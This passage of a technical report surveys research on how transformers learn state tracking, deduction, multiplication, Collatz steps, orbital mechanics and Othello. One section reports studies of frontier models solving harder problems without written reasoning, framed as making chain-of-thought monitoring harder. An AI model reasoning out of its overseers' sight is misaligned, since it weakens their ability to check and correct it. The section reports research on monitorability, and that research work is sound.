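With either method, accuracy fell steeply soon after sequences exceeded the training length. A general procedure for composing permutations would work at any length the layers allow, and 12 layers of perfect pairing could in principle cover 4,096 (2¹²) permutations. The models had learned an efficient method only for the lengths in their training data.

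These experiments gave the model a target at every position, unlike ordinary text. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into next-token prediction. It used records of programming sessions in which some lines rearrange variables and others print a value, so the text reveals the state only occasionally. Transformers failed in this setting, but some linear recurrent networks succeeded. These networks update a memory by a matrix multiplication at each token.

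Permutations can be written as matrices and composed by matrix multiplication, so such a network can store the whole computation in its memory, provided the matrix it applies at each step depends on the current token. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) added this dependence to a standard state-space model, and a single layer then learned to compose permutations. The results of Siems and colleagues therefore reflect how well the architecture suits the task, which no measure of the data alone would include.

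### Composing hidden permutations

A model that tracks rooms can read every permutation in its input. In 2025, Zixuan Wang and colleagues studied a harder task in which half of the permutations are hidden. Each example provides k permutations, and the correct answer comes from composing them alternately with k hidden ones that are the same in every example. A transformer with a number of layers proportional to log k can represent the solution.

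Wang and colleagues proved that a statistical query learner limited to polynomially many queries needs a number of examples exponential in k. As with sparse parity, a nearly correct guess is hardly more accurate than a random one. If a learner knows all the hidden permutations but one and guesses that one at random, it will almost always move to the wrong object at that step, and applying the later permutations will still leave it with the wrong final answer.

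Adding easier examples to the training data removes the obstacle. If some examples involve only the first hidden permutation, a learner can find it directly, then use examples with two hidden permutations to find the second, and so on. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a transformer of logarithmic depth learns the task with time and data polynomial in k if the training data include compositions of every length up to k. This holds whether the short compositions come first or all lengths are mixed from the start.

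Training on a mixture of easy and hard examples works without a schedule because the easy examples provide a usable gradient while the hard ones still provide none. Li and colleagues' training data was also a mixture, since each list of 100 permutations contained a problem of every shorter length. Removing the short problems from a dataset could make the rule exponentially harder to find, even though the rule's description and the work of applying it would stay the same.

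### Written steps and repeated layers

If a model writes out the order after each swap, each forward pass has to do at most one composition. The written order goes back in at the first layer, so a 12-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 12,000 layers in sequence. A transformer can track any process with finitely many states if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the length of the input.

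Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a chain of logarithmic length is too short to take the model beyond TC⁰. A chain of log₂n bits has only n possible versions, so a circuit with a fixed number of layers can examine all of them at once, checking each bit against what the model would have written after the preceding bits.

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds serial steps to the forward pass without adding weights. (The looped model that predicted rule 54 instead wrote its intermediate rows out as text.) Looping also preserves more information between rounds than writing out tokens does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits back to the first layer, while a loop passes on the full vector at every position.

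Training data that include written steps also make learning easier, as with sparse parity. But a model that has learned to write correct steps for short lists may fail on longer ones. Huang and colleagues analysed this for a one-layer transformer that tracks a value through a series of actions and writes the value after each one. At every step, the model has to attend to both the latest value and the next action in the text.

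Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn this task from short examples. How well the trained model handles longer lists depends on the type of action. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as with turns of a dial, the model handles lists much longer than those it was trained on. If the actions are permutations and the value is the position of one object, it handles only lists longer than the training lists by a constant factor. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply attention concentrates on the right two places. Longer lists contain more irrelevant text, which interferes when attention is weakly concentrated. Their experiments showed the same difference. After training on five steps, the model worked on far longer lists for a dial with six positions but not for permutations of five objects.

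However, training the model on its own answers to lists of 10 steps, then 20, then 40, increased the length it could solve each time. Huang and colleagues proved that this procedure can continue up to the longest list the model's vocabulary allows. This is again easy-to-hard training, but only the shortest examples need correct answers from an outside source.

Current models also make mistakes on long chains of written steps. *Learning to Read Events* tested ten models on five documents with 1,000 room swaps each. Three models solved all five by written reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. Five documents are a small sample, but the spread is plausible because small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of single steps right would finish 1,000 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time.

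### Deduction with and without a written proof

The last row of the table concerns reasoning from rules such as "if A and B, then C". Given some facts, we apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat until the query appears or nothing new follows. Unlike composing permutations, repeating these rounds has no known general shortcut. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured how closely a transformer can approximate this process without writing out the steps.

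They call the number of rounds "logical depth". This report uses "proof depth" instead, because Bennett's logical depth is an unrelated measure. The training problems had up to 30 statements and a proof depth of up to six. The test problems had up to 60 statements and a proof depth of up to twelve, and some came from a different generator.

Vompa and Tammet first had to remove statistical clues to the answers. In the original data, problems in which the query appeared more often were more likely to be provable (correlation 0.43). Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers lowered this correlation to 0.08. On problems within the training range, the change did not clearly help models trained only on direct answers. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model relying entirely on such clues has no usable signal left once they are removed.

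A second change supplied that signal by training the same network on both direct answers and written proofs, without giving it access to the proof when it answered directly. This raised direct accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points on problems from the other generator that were within the trained range of sizes and depths. When the network was trained with proofs, removing the clues also helped by about 7 points. On problems larger and deeper than those in training, however, training with proofs raised direct accuracy by less than one point.

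Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 let direct answers catch up with written proofs on problems up to depth six. In the deeper networks, a simple readout identified more reliably which intermediate statements were provable, which suggests that the layers were carrying out something like the rounds of deduction. Beyond depth six, written proofs remained better regardless of the number of layers. In principle, six rounds of rule application would have been enough for the training problems, so the networks used their layers far less efficiently than the procedure allows.

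A looped network, which applied one layer eight times, outperformed an ordinary eight-layer network by about 7 percentage points on problems from the other generator when the layer included a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. Without that part, there was no clear difference. Reusing one layer encourages the network to learn a single step and repeat it, which suits a process made of identical rounds.

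### Frontier models without written steps

The same question arises for the largest language models, which normally write long chains of thought. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier.

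These minutes measure difficulty for people, so we cannot convert them into serial steps. A student works mostly in sequence, but a model can recall a known result, try several approaches at once or combine partial results in rounds, as the permutation trackers did. A problem with a long written solution may therefore need few serial steps. Working through a list of a few hundred swaps takes a patient person only minutes, but it may still exceed what a model can do in one pass.

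OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improve unwritten reasoning. The base model is the model after next-token training on general text and before any later training. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits, so lower perplexity means better prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer draganover, also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without a chain of thought.

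A network's loss could fall without added layers because it uses the existing ones better, such as by pairing steps that an earlier model handled one by one, or because it stores more results and can skip some steps. Architectural changes can add serial steps directly. According to a news report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, part of the rise from six minutes to 40 may come from extra passes through the same layers, but AISI's estimates do not separate this from the effect of better training.

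## Multiplication and the Collatz map

A few lines of code can multiply two numbers, and so can circuits with a fixed number of layers, so multiplication does not need the growing serial depth that tracking five objects seems to need. But in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues found that a small transformer trained only on problems and answers got fewer than 1 per cent of products of two four-digit numbers right. A function from the Collatz problem also has a very short program. Networks of a single design learned it with accuracies from 25 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the base in which the numbers were written, such as base 3 or base 24.

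### Why the middle digits are hard

To multiply 8,331 by 5,015, we multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, add up the products that belong to each place, and carry.

| Place | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 1 + 15 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 3 + 15 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 5 + 0 + 3 + 40 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
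| Ten thousands | 15 + 0 + 8 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 15 + 0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, the running sum at place k is

(the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from place k − 1.

Dividing the running sum by 10 gives the digit of the answer as the remainder and the next carry as the quotient.

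Each carry depends on all the lower places. The units digit depends on one pair of digits, but the thousands digit depends on ten pairs, four directly and six through the carry. The ten-thousands digit depends on 13. The top digit can depend on all 16 pairs, but the leading digits of the two numbers usually narrow the top digit's value down to one or two possibilities.

### Working that disappears during training

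Bai and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. A transformer trained only on problems and answers got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but almost no complete products. It did equally badly on the problems it had trained on, so it had not memorised them. A 12-layer network did no better.

The same small network reached 100 per cent accuracy on new problems when trained with implicit chain of thought, a method that Yuntian Deng and colleagues had developed. At first, the training text includes the working. For 12 × 34, it gives the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408, before the answer. After each pass through the data, the training program deletes eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remain. By the end, both networks train on the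 same kind of text, so the difference in accuracy must come from the weights that the earlier stages produced.

The parity proof in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* uses the same kind of training, but each stage deletes the tokens for a whole level of the computation. One more layer then learns to compute what those tokens supplied, so a parity on k positions takes log₂k stages instead of k − 1.

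Bai and colleagues found a similar division of labour in the multiplication network. Each head in the first layer attends to only two digits at a time and stores information about that pair at the current position in the text. When the model writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the few positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit, one of these positions holds two of the three pairs that contribute directly: the two tens digits, and the units digit of the first number with the hundreds digit of the second.

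The network also arranges the ten digits in a way that suits arithmetic with remainders. In its last layer, the digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Each edge between the two pentagons joins digits that differ by 5. The network trained without intermediate steps has no such arrangement, and a linear readout recovers the running sums from that network much less accurately.

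### Repairing ordinary training

Without the working, the network soon learned the units, tens and top digits, and later the hundreds. Its loss on the four digits from the thousands to the millions levelled off. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. The evidence is incomplete, because a network can make progress while its loss stays flat, as happens with sparse parity. They trained for up to 60 passes through the data without improvement, but a much longer run might have succeeded.

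They then fixed ordinary training by also requiring a linear readout from two heads in the second layer to predict the running sum at each digit of the answer. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing any written intermediate steps. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones.

The running sum probably helps because it rewards partial progress. Suppose a partly trained network misses the product 3 × 1 in the thousands place of our example. Its running sum is 46 instead of 49, a small error that shrinks as the network begins to include the missing product. Its output digit is 6 instead of 9, and under the usual loss, 6 is no closer to 9 than any other wrong digit is. But as with written steps for parity, whoever supplies the running sums must already know the algorithm.

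### Changing the layout of the digits

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, the need to combine digits from distant positions. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the digits in a line. Wei puts the products of all pairs of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid. At each step, values move diagonally towards one edge, where carries pass between neighbouring cells, so no cell needs information from distant cells.

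A cellular automaton with 321 trainable weights learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then correctly multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits in every test. Transformers trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the step on larger grids.

Besides changing the distance between digits, the experiment put all the digit products in the starting grid and included the correct result of every step in the training data. The network therefore had to learn only one local rule from direct examples, which is much easier than discovering the algorithm from finished answers.

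Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, applied the same idea to a language model with 0.8 billion weights. A conventional program shows the model three cells of a worksheet at a time, and the model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Multiplication requires only 1,553 different three-cell views, and the trained model handles all of them correctly. Mohsenvand proved that this makes its products exact for numbers of any length, provided the conventional program is correct.

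Large models no longer need this help with numbers of moderate length. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten other models 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered all of them correctly by written reasoning, with no tools mentioned. Among the other open-weight models, Mistral-Large-4 solved only 7 of the 20 products of 20-digit numbers and GLM-5.3 solved 2, mostly because they reached their 32,768-token limit. These results do not show whether any of the models can multiply such numbers in a single pass.

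### The long Collatz step

The Collatz map halves an even number n and replaces an odd one with (3n + 1)/2. Mathematicians conjecture that repeating the map from any positive whole number eventually reaches 1, but computing individual steps does not require settling the conjecture.

A long Collatz step starts from an odd number. It applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 27, the first up-step gives (81 + 1)/2 = 41 and the second gives (123 + 1)/2 = 62. This is even, and one halving gives 31. If k is the number of up-steps and k′ the number of halvings, the result is

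((3/2)ᵏ × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For 27, k is 2 and k′ is 1, so the formula gives (9/4 × 28 − 1)/2 = 31.

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) trained 56 transformers to predict the result of a long Collatz step, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Each model trained on about 300 million pairs, with random odd inputs up to 10¹². A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. There are 500 billion possible inputs, so the models could not have memorised the test answers.

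The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7 per cent accuracy, and those for nearly all even bases reached at least 88 per cent. Most models for odd bases ended between 55 and 82 per cent, but those for bases 11 and 3 reached only 37 and 25 per cent.

### One binary ending at a time

Accuracy rose in jumps and plateaued at the same levels in every base. At each jump, a model learned to predict one or more new classes of inputs almost perfectly, and still got nearly all inputs outside the learned classes wrong. The inputs in a class share the same last few binary digits, even when the model reads and writes numbers in base 15 or 17.

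| Binary ending | Example | Up-steps k | Halvings k′ | Share of odd inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 17 → 26 → 13 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1011 | 27 → 41 → 62 → 31 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 00111 | 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% |

A model that has learned only the first class is 25 per cent accurate. Learning the second class as well raises this to 37.5 per cent, and learning all four raises it to 56.25 per cent. These figures match the final accuracies of many of the models trained in odd bases.

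The binary ending of n determines how often each loop repeats. An up-step multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, which removes one factor of 2. The number of factors of 2 in n + 1 equals the number of ones at the end of n in binary. For example, 27 is 11011 in binary, which ends in two ones, and 27 + 1 is 28 = 4 × 7, so 27 begins with exactly two up-steps in a row.

The number of halvings is harder to read off. Suppose there is one up-step, so n ends in 01 and equals 4m + 1 for some m. The up-step gives 6m + 2, and one halving gives 3m + 1. This is odd if m is even, that is, if n ends in 001. If m is odd, at least one more halving follows. Charton and Narayanan prove that, in general, the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both k and k′. Each additional step of either kind therefore halves the share of inputs in a class. The models learned the classes roughly in order from most common to rarest.

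### Correct arithmetic with the wrong loop length

In odd bases, about 70 per cent of errors were too large by exactly a power of two, and the model had nearly always used the largest number of halvings it had learned for that number of up-steps. For example, the base-27 model learned to handle one up-step followed by up to three halvings. Starting from 53, one up-step gives 80, and four halvings then give 5. A model that has learned only three halvings gives 10, twice the right answer.

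When an input needed more up-steps than the model had learned to handle, the model usually answered as if the input needed the largest number of up-steps it had learned, followed by one halving. In even bases, many wrong answers had the same cause but differed slightly from an exact power of two, because the models had learned that every answer is odd. Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90 per cent of failures the model did the right arithmetic with the wrong loop length.

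Predicting only k and k′ is a simpler task because the model can skip the arithmetic. This simplification worked for bases that are powers of two, where the input already shows the binary ending. But every odd-base model got stuck at 25 per cent accuracy by always answering k = k′ = 1, and base 30 fell from 89 per cent on the full task to 56 per cent. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the simpler task gives less useful feedback. The constant answer gets at least one of the two numbers right 75 per cent of the time, so small improvements barely change the loss.

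Learning the easy classes also seems to help models learn the harder ones. In another experiment, Charton and Narayanan made every number of up-steps from 1 to 16 equally common in the training data. This raised accuracy in base 24 to nearly 100 per cent, but the odd-base models got almost nothing right, even on the classes they had previously learned.

### What the number base changes

In an even base, the last digit determines whether a number is odd or even. In base 32 it also gives the last five binary digits, and in base 24 the last three. In an odd base, whether a number is odd or even depends on every digit. A number in base 3 is odd exactly when its digits add up to an odd number, and inputs up to 10¹² have as many as 26 digits. To find the next binary digits, a model must compute weighted sums of the base-3 digits and take the remainders of those sums after division by 4, 8 and so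 on. Charton and Narayanan could not determine how the odd-base models do this. When they trained models to convert between bases, almost all failed unless one base was a multiple of the other.

The choice of base changes accuracy by a factor of four but, as with the random number generators, barely affects K^t or logical depth. The random inputs in 300 million training pairs contain about 12 billion bits, and converting them to another base adds at most a few hundred bits of program and a few dozen divisions per number.

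The way carries spread is a more specific measure that can sometimes predict the effect of the base. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on a single Collatz step (n/2 for even n, 3n + 1 for odd n) and examined this spread. In base 6, tripling the digit 3 gives 9, 10 or 11, depending on the incoming carry, so the outgoing carry is always 1. In base 8, tripling the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so the outgoing carry is 1 or 2. A change in the last digit can therefore affect digits much further to the left in base 8 but not in base 6.

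Before training the models, Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted that bases divisible by 3 would need less data, because their carries do not spread in this way. Base 6 needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90 per cent accuracy, while base 8 needed about 6,000, even though numbers are longer in base 6. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, the bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones. The measure does not explain why bases 12 and 24 needed several times as much data as base 6, since it gives all three the same value.

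### Would more training close the gap?

The low scores in some bases might only mean that training stopped too early. The learning curves give this explanation some support. Charton notes in the slides for *Mathematical Discovery* that models learn faster in some bases than in others but pass through the same accuracy levels in all of them, so a model at 55 per cent may be at an earlier stage than one at 92 per cent. Base 7 reached 70 per cent in Charton and Narayanan's main results but only 37 per cent in the baseline for a later comparison, so the base alone does not determine the final accuracy. With a single step, every base that Gomezjurado Gonzalez tested reached full accuracy once there was enough data.

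Nobody knows how much more data would be enough to learn the long step. Accuracy stays almost flat between jumps, so the curves do not show when, or whether, the next jump will come. The base-3 model had seen about 37 million examples of the second class without learning it. Even the base-24 model failed on every test input with 11 or more up-steps, although its training data included nearly 300,000 such inputs. If all bases eventually reached the same accuracy, they would still have needed very different amounts of data, and neither K^t nor logical depth would have predicted that difference.

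## Planetary orbits and board games: learning causal mechanisms

With enough data, unlimited computing time would solve nearly all the learning problems discussed so far. The mechanisms behind natural data can also take too much compute to run or find. But some are hard to learn because two mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations and still respond differently when someone interferes with them. If the data contain only those observations, no amount of compute can determine which mechanism produced them.

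### Three mechanisms with the same data

Suppose two measurements, X and Y, follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), each with average 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One mechanism that could produce them draws X first and then computes Y = 0.8X + 0.6N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with average 0 and variance 1. The variance of Y is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Another draws Y first and computes X = 0.8Y + 0.6N. In a third, X and Y don't affect each other, but both depend on a hidden cause. All three mechanisms can generate the same distribution of pairs, because averages, variances and correlations fully determine a joint Gaussian distribution.

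They differ when an experimenter sets one of the values by force:

| Mechanism | Average Y when we observe X = 2 | Average Y when we set X to 2 | Average X when we set Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

A next-token predictor trained on a list of such pairs has the same lowest possible loss in all three cases. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) notes that the direction of causation between two variables cannot be inferred from their joint distribution without further assumptions. If the noise is uniform instead of Gaussian, for example, a statistician can find the direction by assuming a linear relationship and no hidden cause.

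The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions: what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published the causal hierarchy theorem. As Richens and Everitt summarise it, complete knowledge of the observational distribution is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. The exceptions make up a share of zero among all possible causal models. Observations can still answer some causal questions, especially for a researcher who already knows part of the causal structure.

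*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example from physics. An object circles a fixed centre at distance 1 with speed 1. The attraction could be gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or a spring-like force, which grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both have strength 1 at distance 1, so they produce the same motion, and we could not tell them apart even from an endless, error-free recording of it. But if we release the object from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force.

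Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if, for each pair of different candidate laws, some permitted experiment distinguishes the two. Their budget covers only data collection, because further computation on the same recording cannot replace a missing experiment.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Gravity pulls a planet towards a point off to one side of its elongated orbit, whereas a spring-like force would pull it towards the middle, so such orbits distinguish the two forces. A large collection of planetary orbits therefore contains enough information to determine how gravity changes with distance, and the law takes only a few operations to apply.

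In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would learn this law from such a collection. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded positions every week in half of them and every six months in the rest. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins spanning −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance between Earth and the sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position.

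The model accurately predicted orbits in new solar systems. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a predictor that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

A person who knows Newton's laws can apply them to a new problem after seeing a few examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on small new tasks to see how it generalised, a method they call an inductive bias probe. In one test, they trained 100 copies, each on 100 values of a different simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that relied on these quantities would give similar answers for systems in similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

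In other tests, the model had to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A planet's orbit reveals its acceleration but hardly anything about the force on it, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path. The tests allowed for this. For the planets of our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, and gave the model the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions of the force vectors at the remaining points were poor.

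They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, with at least two correct values from each system in the training data. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples of predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

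Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the network may not have computed any of these five. But the formulas do show that the network's predictions after fine-tuning did not follow the inverse-square law. The predictions still did not follow it when the two masses were similar enough that both bodies moved noticeably.

### Why the shape of the orbit is enough

Johannes Kepler found the geometry of planetary orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained it with a force. To predict a planet's position at any later time, it is enough to know the size, elongation and orientation of its ellipse, the time it takes to complete one revolution, and its position at one moment. The calculation uses Kepler's equation,

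M = E − e sin E,

where M increases steadily from 0 to 2π during each revolution, e measures the elongation, and E is an angle that determines the planet's place on the ellipse. A few rounds of approximation are enough to find E. According to the study's appendix, Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving this equation, so even the program that produced the data did not need to calculate a force at each step.

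A prediction based on force works differently. Over a short interval,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (interval)².

The interval must be much shorter than one revolution. Mercury goes around the sun twice in six months, so a predictor that used this formula would have to take many small steps in sequence to make one six-month prediction. Kepler's method takes about the same amount of computation for any interval. It is a shortcut through the many steps, much as gliders let an observer predict part of rule 54's behaviour without applying the rule.

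Rounding positions into bins also favours fitting an ellipse over inferring the force. Earth's next weekly position differs by about 0.015 AU, roughly one bin width, from a straight-line continuation of its last two positions. For Jupiter, the difference is less than a twentieth of a bin. The last two rounded positions therefore contain very little information about the force, whereas fitting an ellipse to hundreds of positions averages out the rounding errors.

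The ellipse and the force law are compatible descriptions of the same data. If a is half the length of the ellipse and T is the time of one revolution, the acceleration at distance r is 4π²a³/(T²r²). A network that has identified the ellipse therefore has enough information to calculate the acceleration. But the loss depends only on predicted positions, so it does not increase if the network leaves out that calculation.

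### Later work on orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training set-up and got a different result. They first found that the bins were a problem, because a transformer starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin and has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the model Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout explained only 86 per cent of the variation in each coordinate, and the points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clusters.

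Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers unrounded coordinates. To stop small errors from building up, they added noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, these models predicted better than models that used binned coordinates at every dataset size tested. The data were simpler than in the original study, with one planet per system and the same central mass throughout.

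The remaining difference depended on how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, linear readouts recovered the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. Models that could use more positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

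With such a short context, the model could not fit an ellipse to a long history, so computing the force was the natural way to predict the next position. However, the readout's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a linear readout can calculate the force from the two input positions and an accurate prediction. Over short intervals, the acceleration is proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one.

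Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, questioned the test instead of the training, arguing that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they left the 109-million-weight model unchanged and trained only a linear readout on its internal activity. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a readout from the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. Symbolic regression on the readout's output found a 1/r² term and other terms that do not belong in the law of gravitation.

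They also found that fine-tuning weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance but preserved its record of mass. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues used stars of many masses when they tested the strength of the force.

Both sets of results can be correct. A trained network's activity can contain information about the force even if the network doesn't build on that information when it learns a new task. Internò and colleagues did not alter this activity to see whether the predicted positions changed, so their readout does not show that the model uses the force to predict orbits. They do show that fine-tuning is an unreliable test, because it can miss information that is present and indicate information that is absent. In a supernova simulation that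 no network had learned to predict well, linear readouts correctly found almost nothing, but full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71 with the target.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a predictive model trained on simulated positions and velocities, without physical labels, developed internal frequencies proportional to a^(−1.4991), where a is the size of the orbit. Kepler's third law gives an exponent of −1.5. This law again describes the orbit, although for circular orbits Newton's inverse-square law follows from it in one line of algebra.

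*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, November 2026) returned to next-token training and added a physical target. During training, a readout also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The model then saw 32 positions and continued the orbit for 128 more without using the readout. Its squared error averaged 0.14 AU² over five runs, compared with 0.86 without the extra target, and was lower in every run. Part of the gain probably came from information in the labels, which the researchers calculated from masses and velocities that the model did not receive. When both versions received the masses and velocities as inputs, the error was 0.14 with the extra target and 0.23 without it, and the target helped in only three of five runs.

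Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, with 25 correct forces per orbit. They scored how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and random directions average 0. Plain next-token training scored 0.34 and the best of nine variants scored 0.54, based on a single pretraining run. The true force simply points toward the star, so even the best variant had learned its direction very incompletely.

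### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter many squares.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on move lists from 20 million Othello games played with random legal moves. The model was given only the names of the squares played, such as D3, without the rules or a picture of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves almost without error, and a readout from its internal activity recovered the colour of the disc on each square.

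*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the readouts in the original study were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves from a record of the moves. Interventions gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that the readout gave a different colour for one disc, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for boards outside the training distribution. The model therefore uses its internal board to choose moves, whereas none of the readout results on orbits show that a model uses the information read out from it.

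Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a linear readout is enough if it labels each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This coding suits a predictor because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) goes beyond separate readouts for the 64 squares to look for structure that reflects squares and colours as distinct concepts.

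The model seems to maintain this board with many local rules rather than one general procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", local rules that each cover a few configurations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons with decision trees, whose inputs include the contents of squares and the square last played. It also summarises earlier work as showing that the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. These findings are compatible, because local rules can together build a board that later layers use.

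Vafa and colleagues found that models often learn only as much of the board as they need to determine the legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the complete board produced many boards that contained mistakes but had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. On small new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if their legal moves matched. The loss rewards this because the next token depends only on which moves are legal.

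Even so, their data show that pretraining on moves helps with larger tasks that depend on the board. A transformer trained from random weights identified which colour had more discs with 75 per cent accuracy, while one pretrained on Othello moves reached 96 per cent. A model that generalises poorly from 100 examples may therefore still have learned something reusable about the board.

*MetaOthello* (2026) trains a single transformer on several versions of Othello, some with different rules for flipping discs. It finds that changing the activity in the last layer can switch the model from one version to another early in a game, but works less well as the game goes on. By then, the earlier layers have already computed the position under the original version's rules, and a change in the last layer comes too late to correct it.

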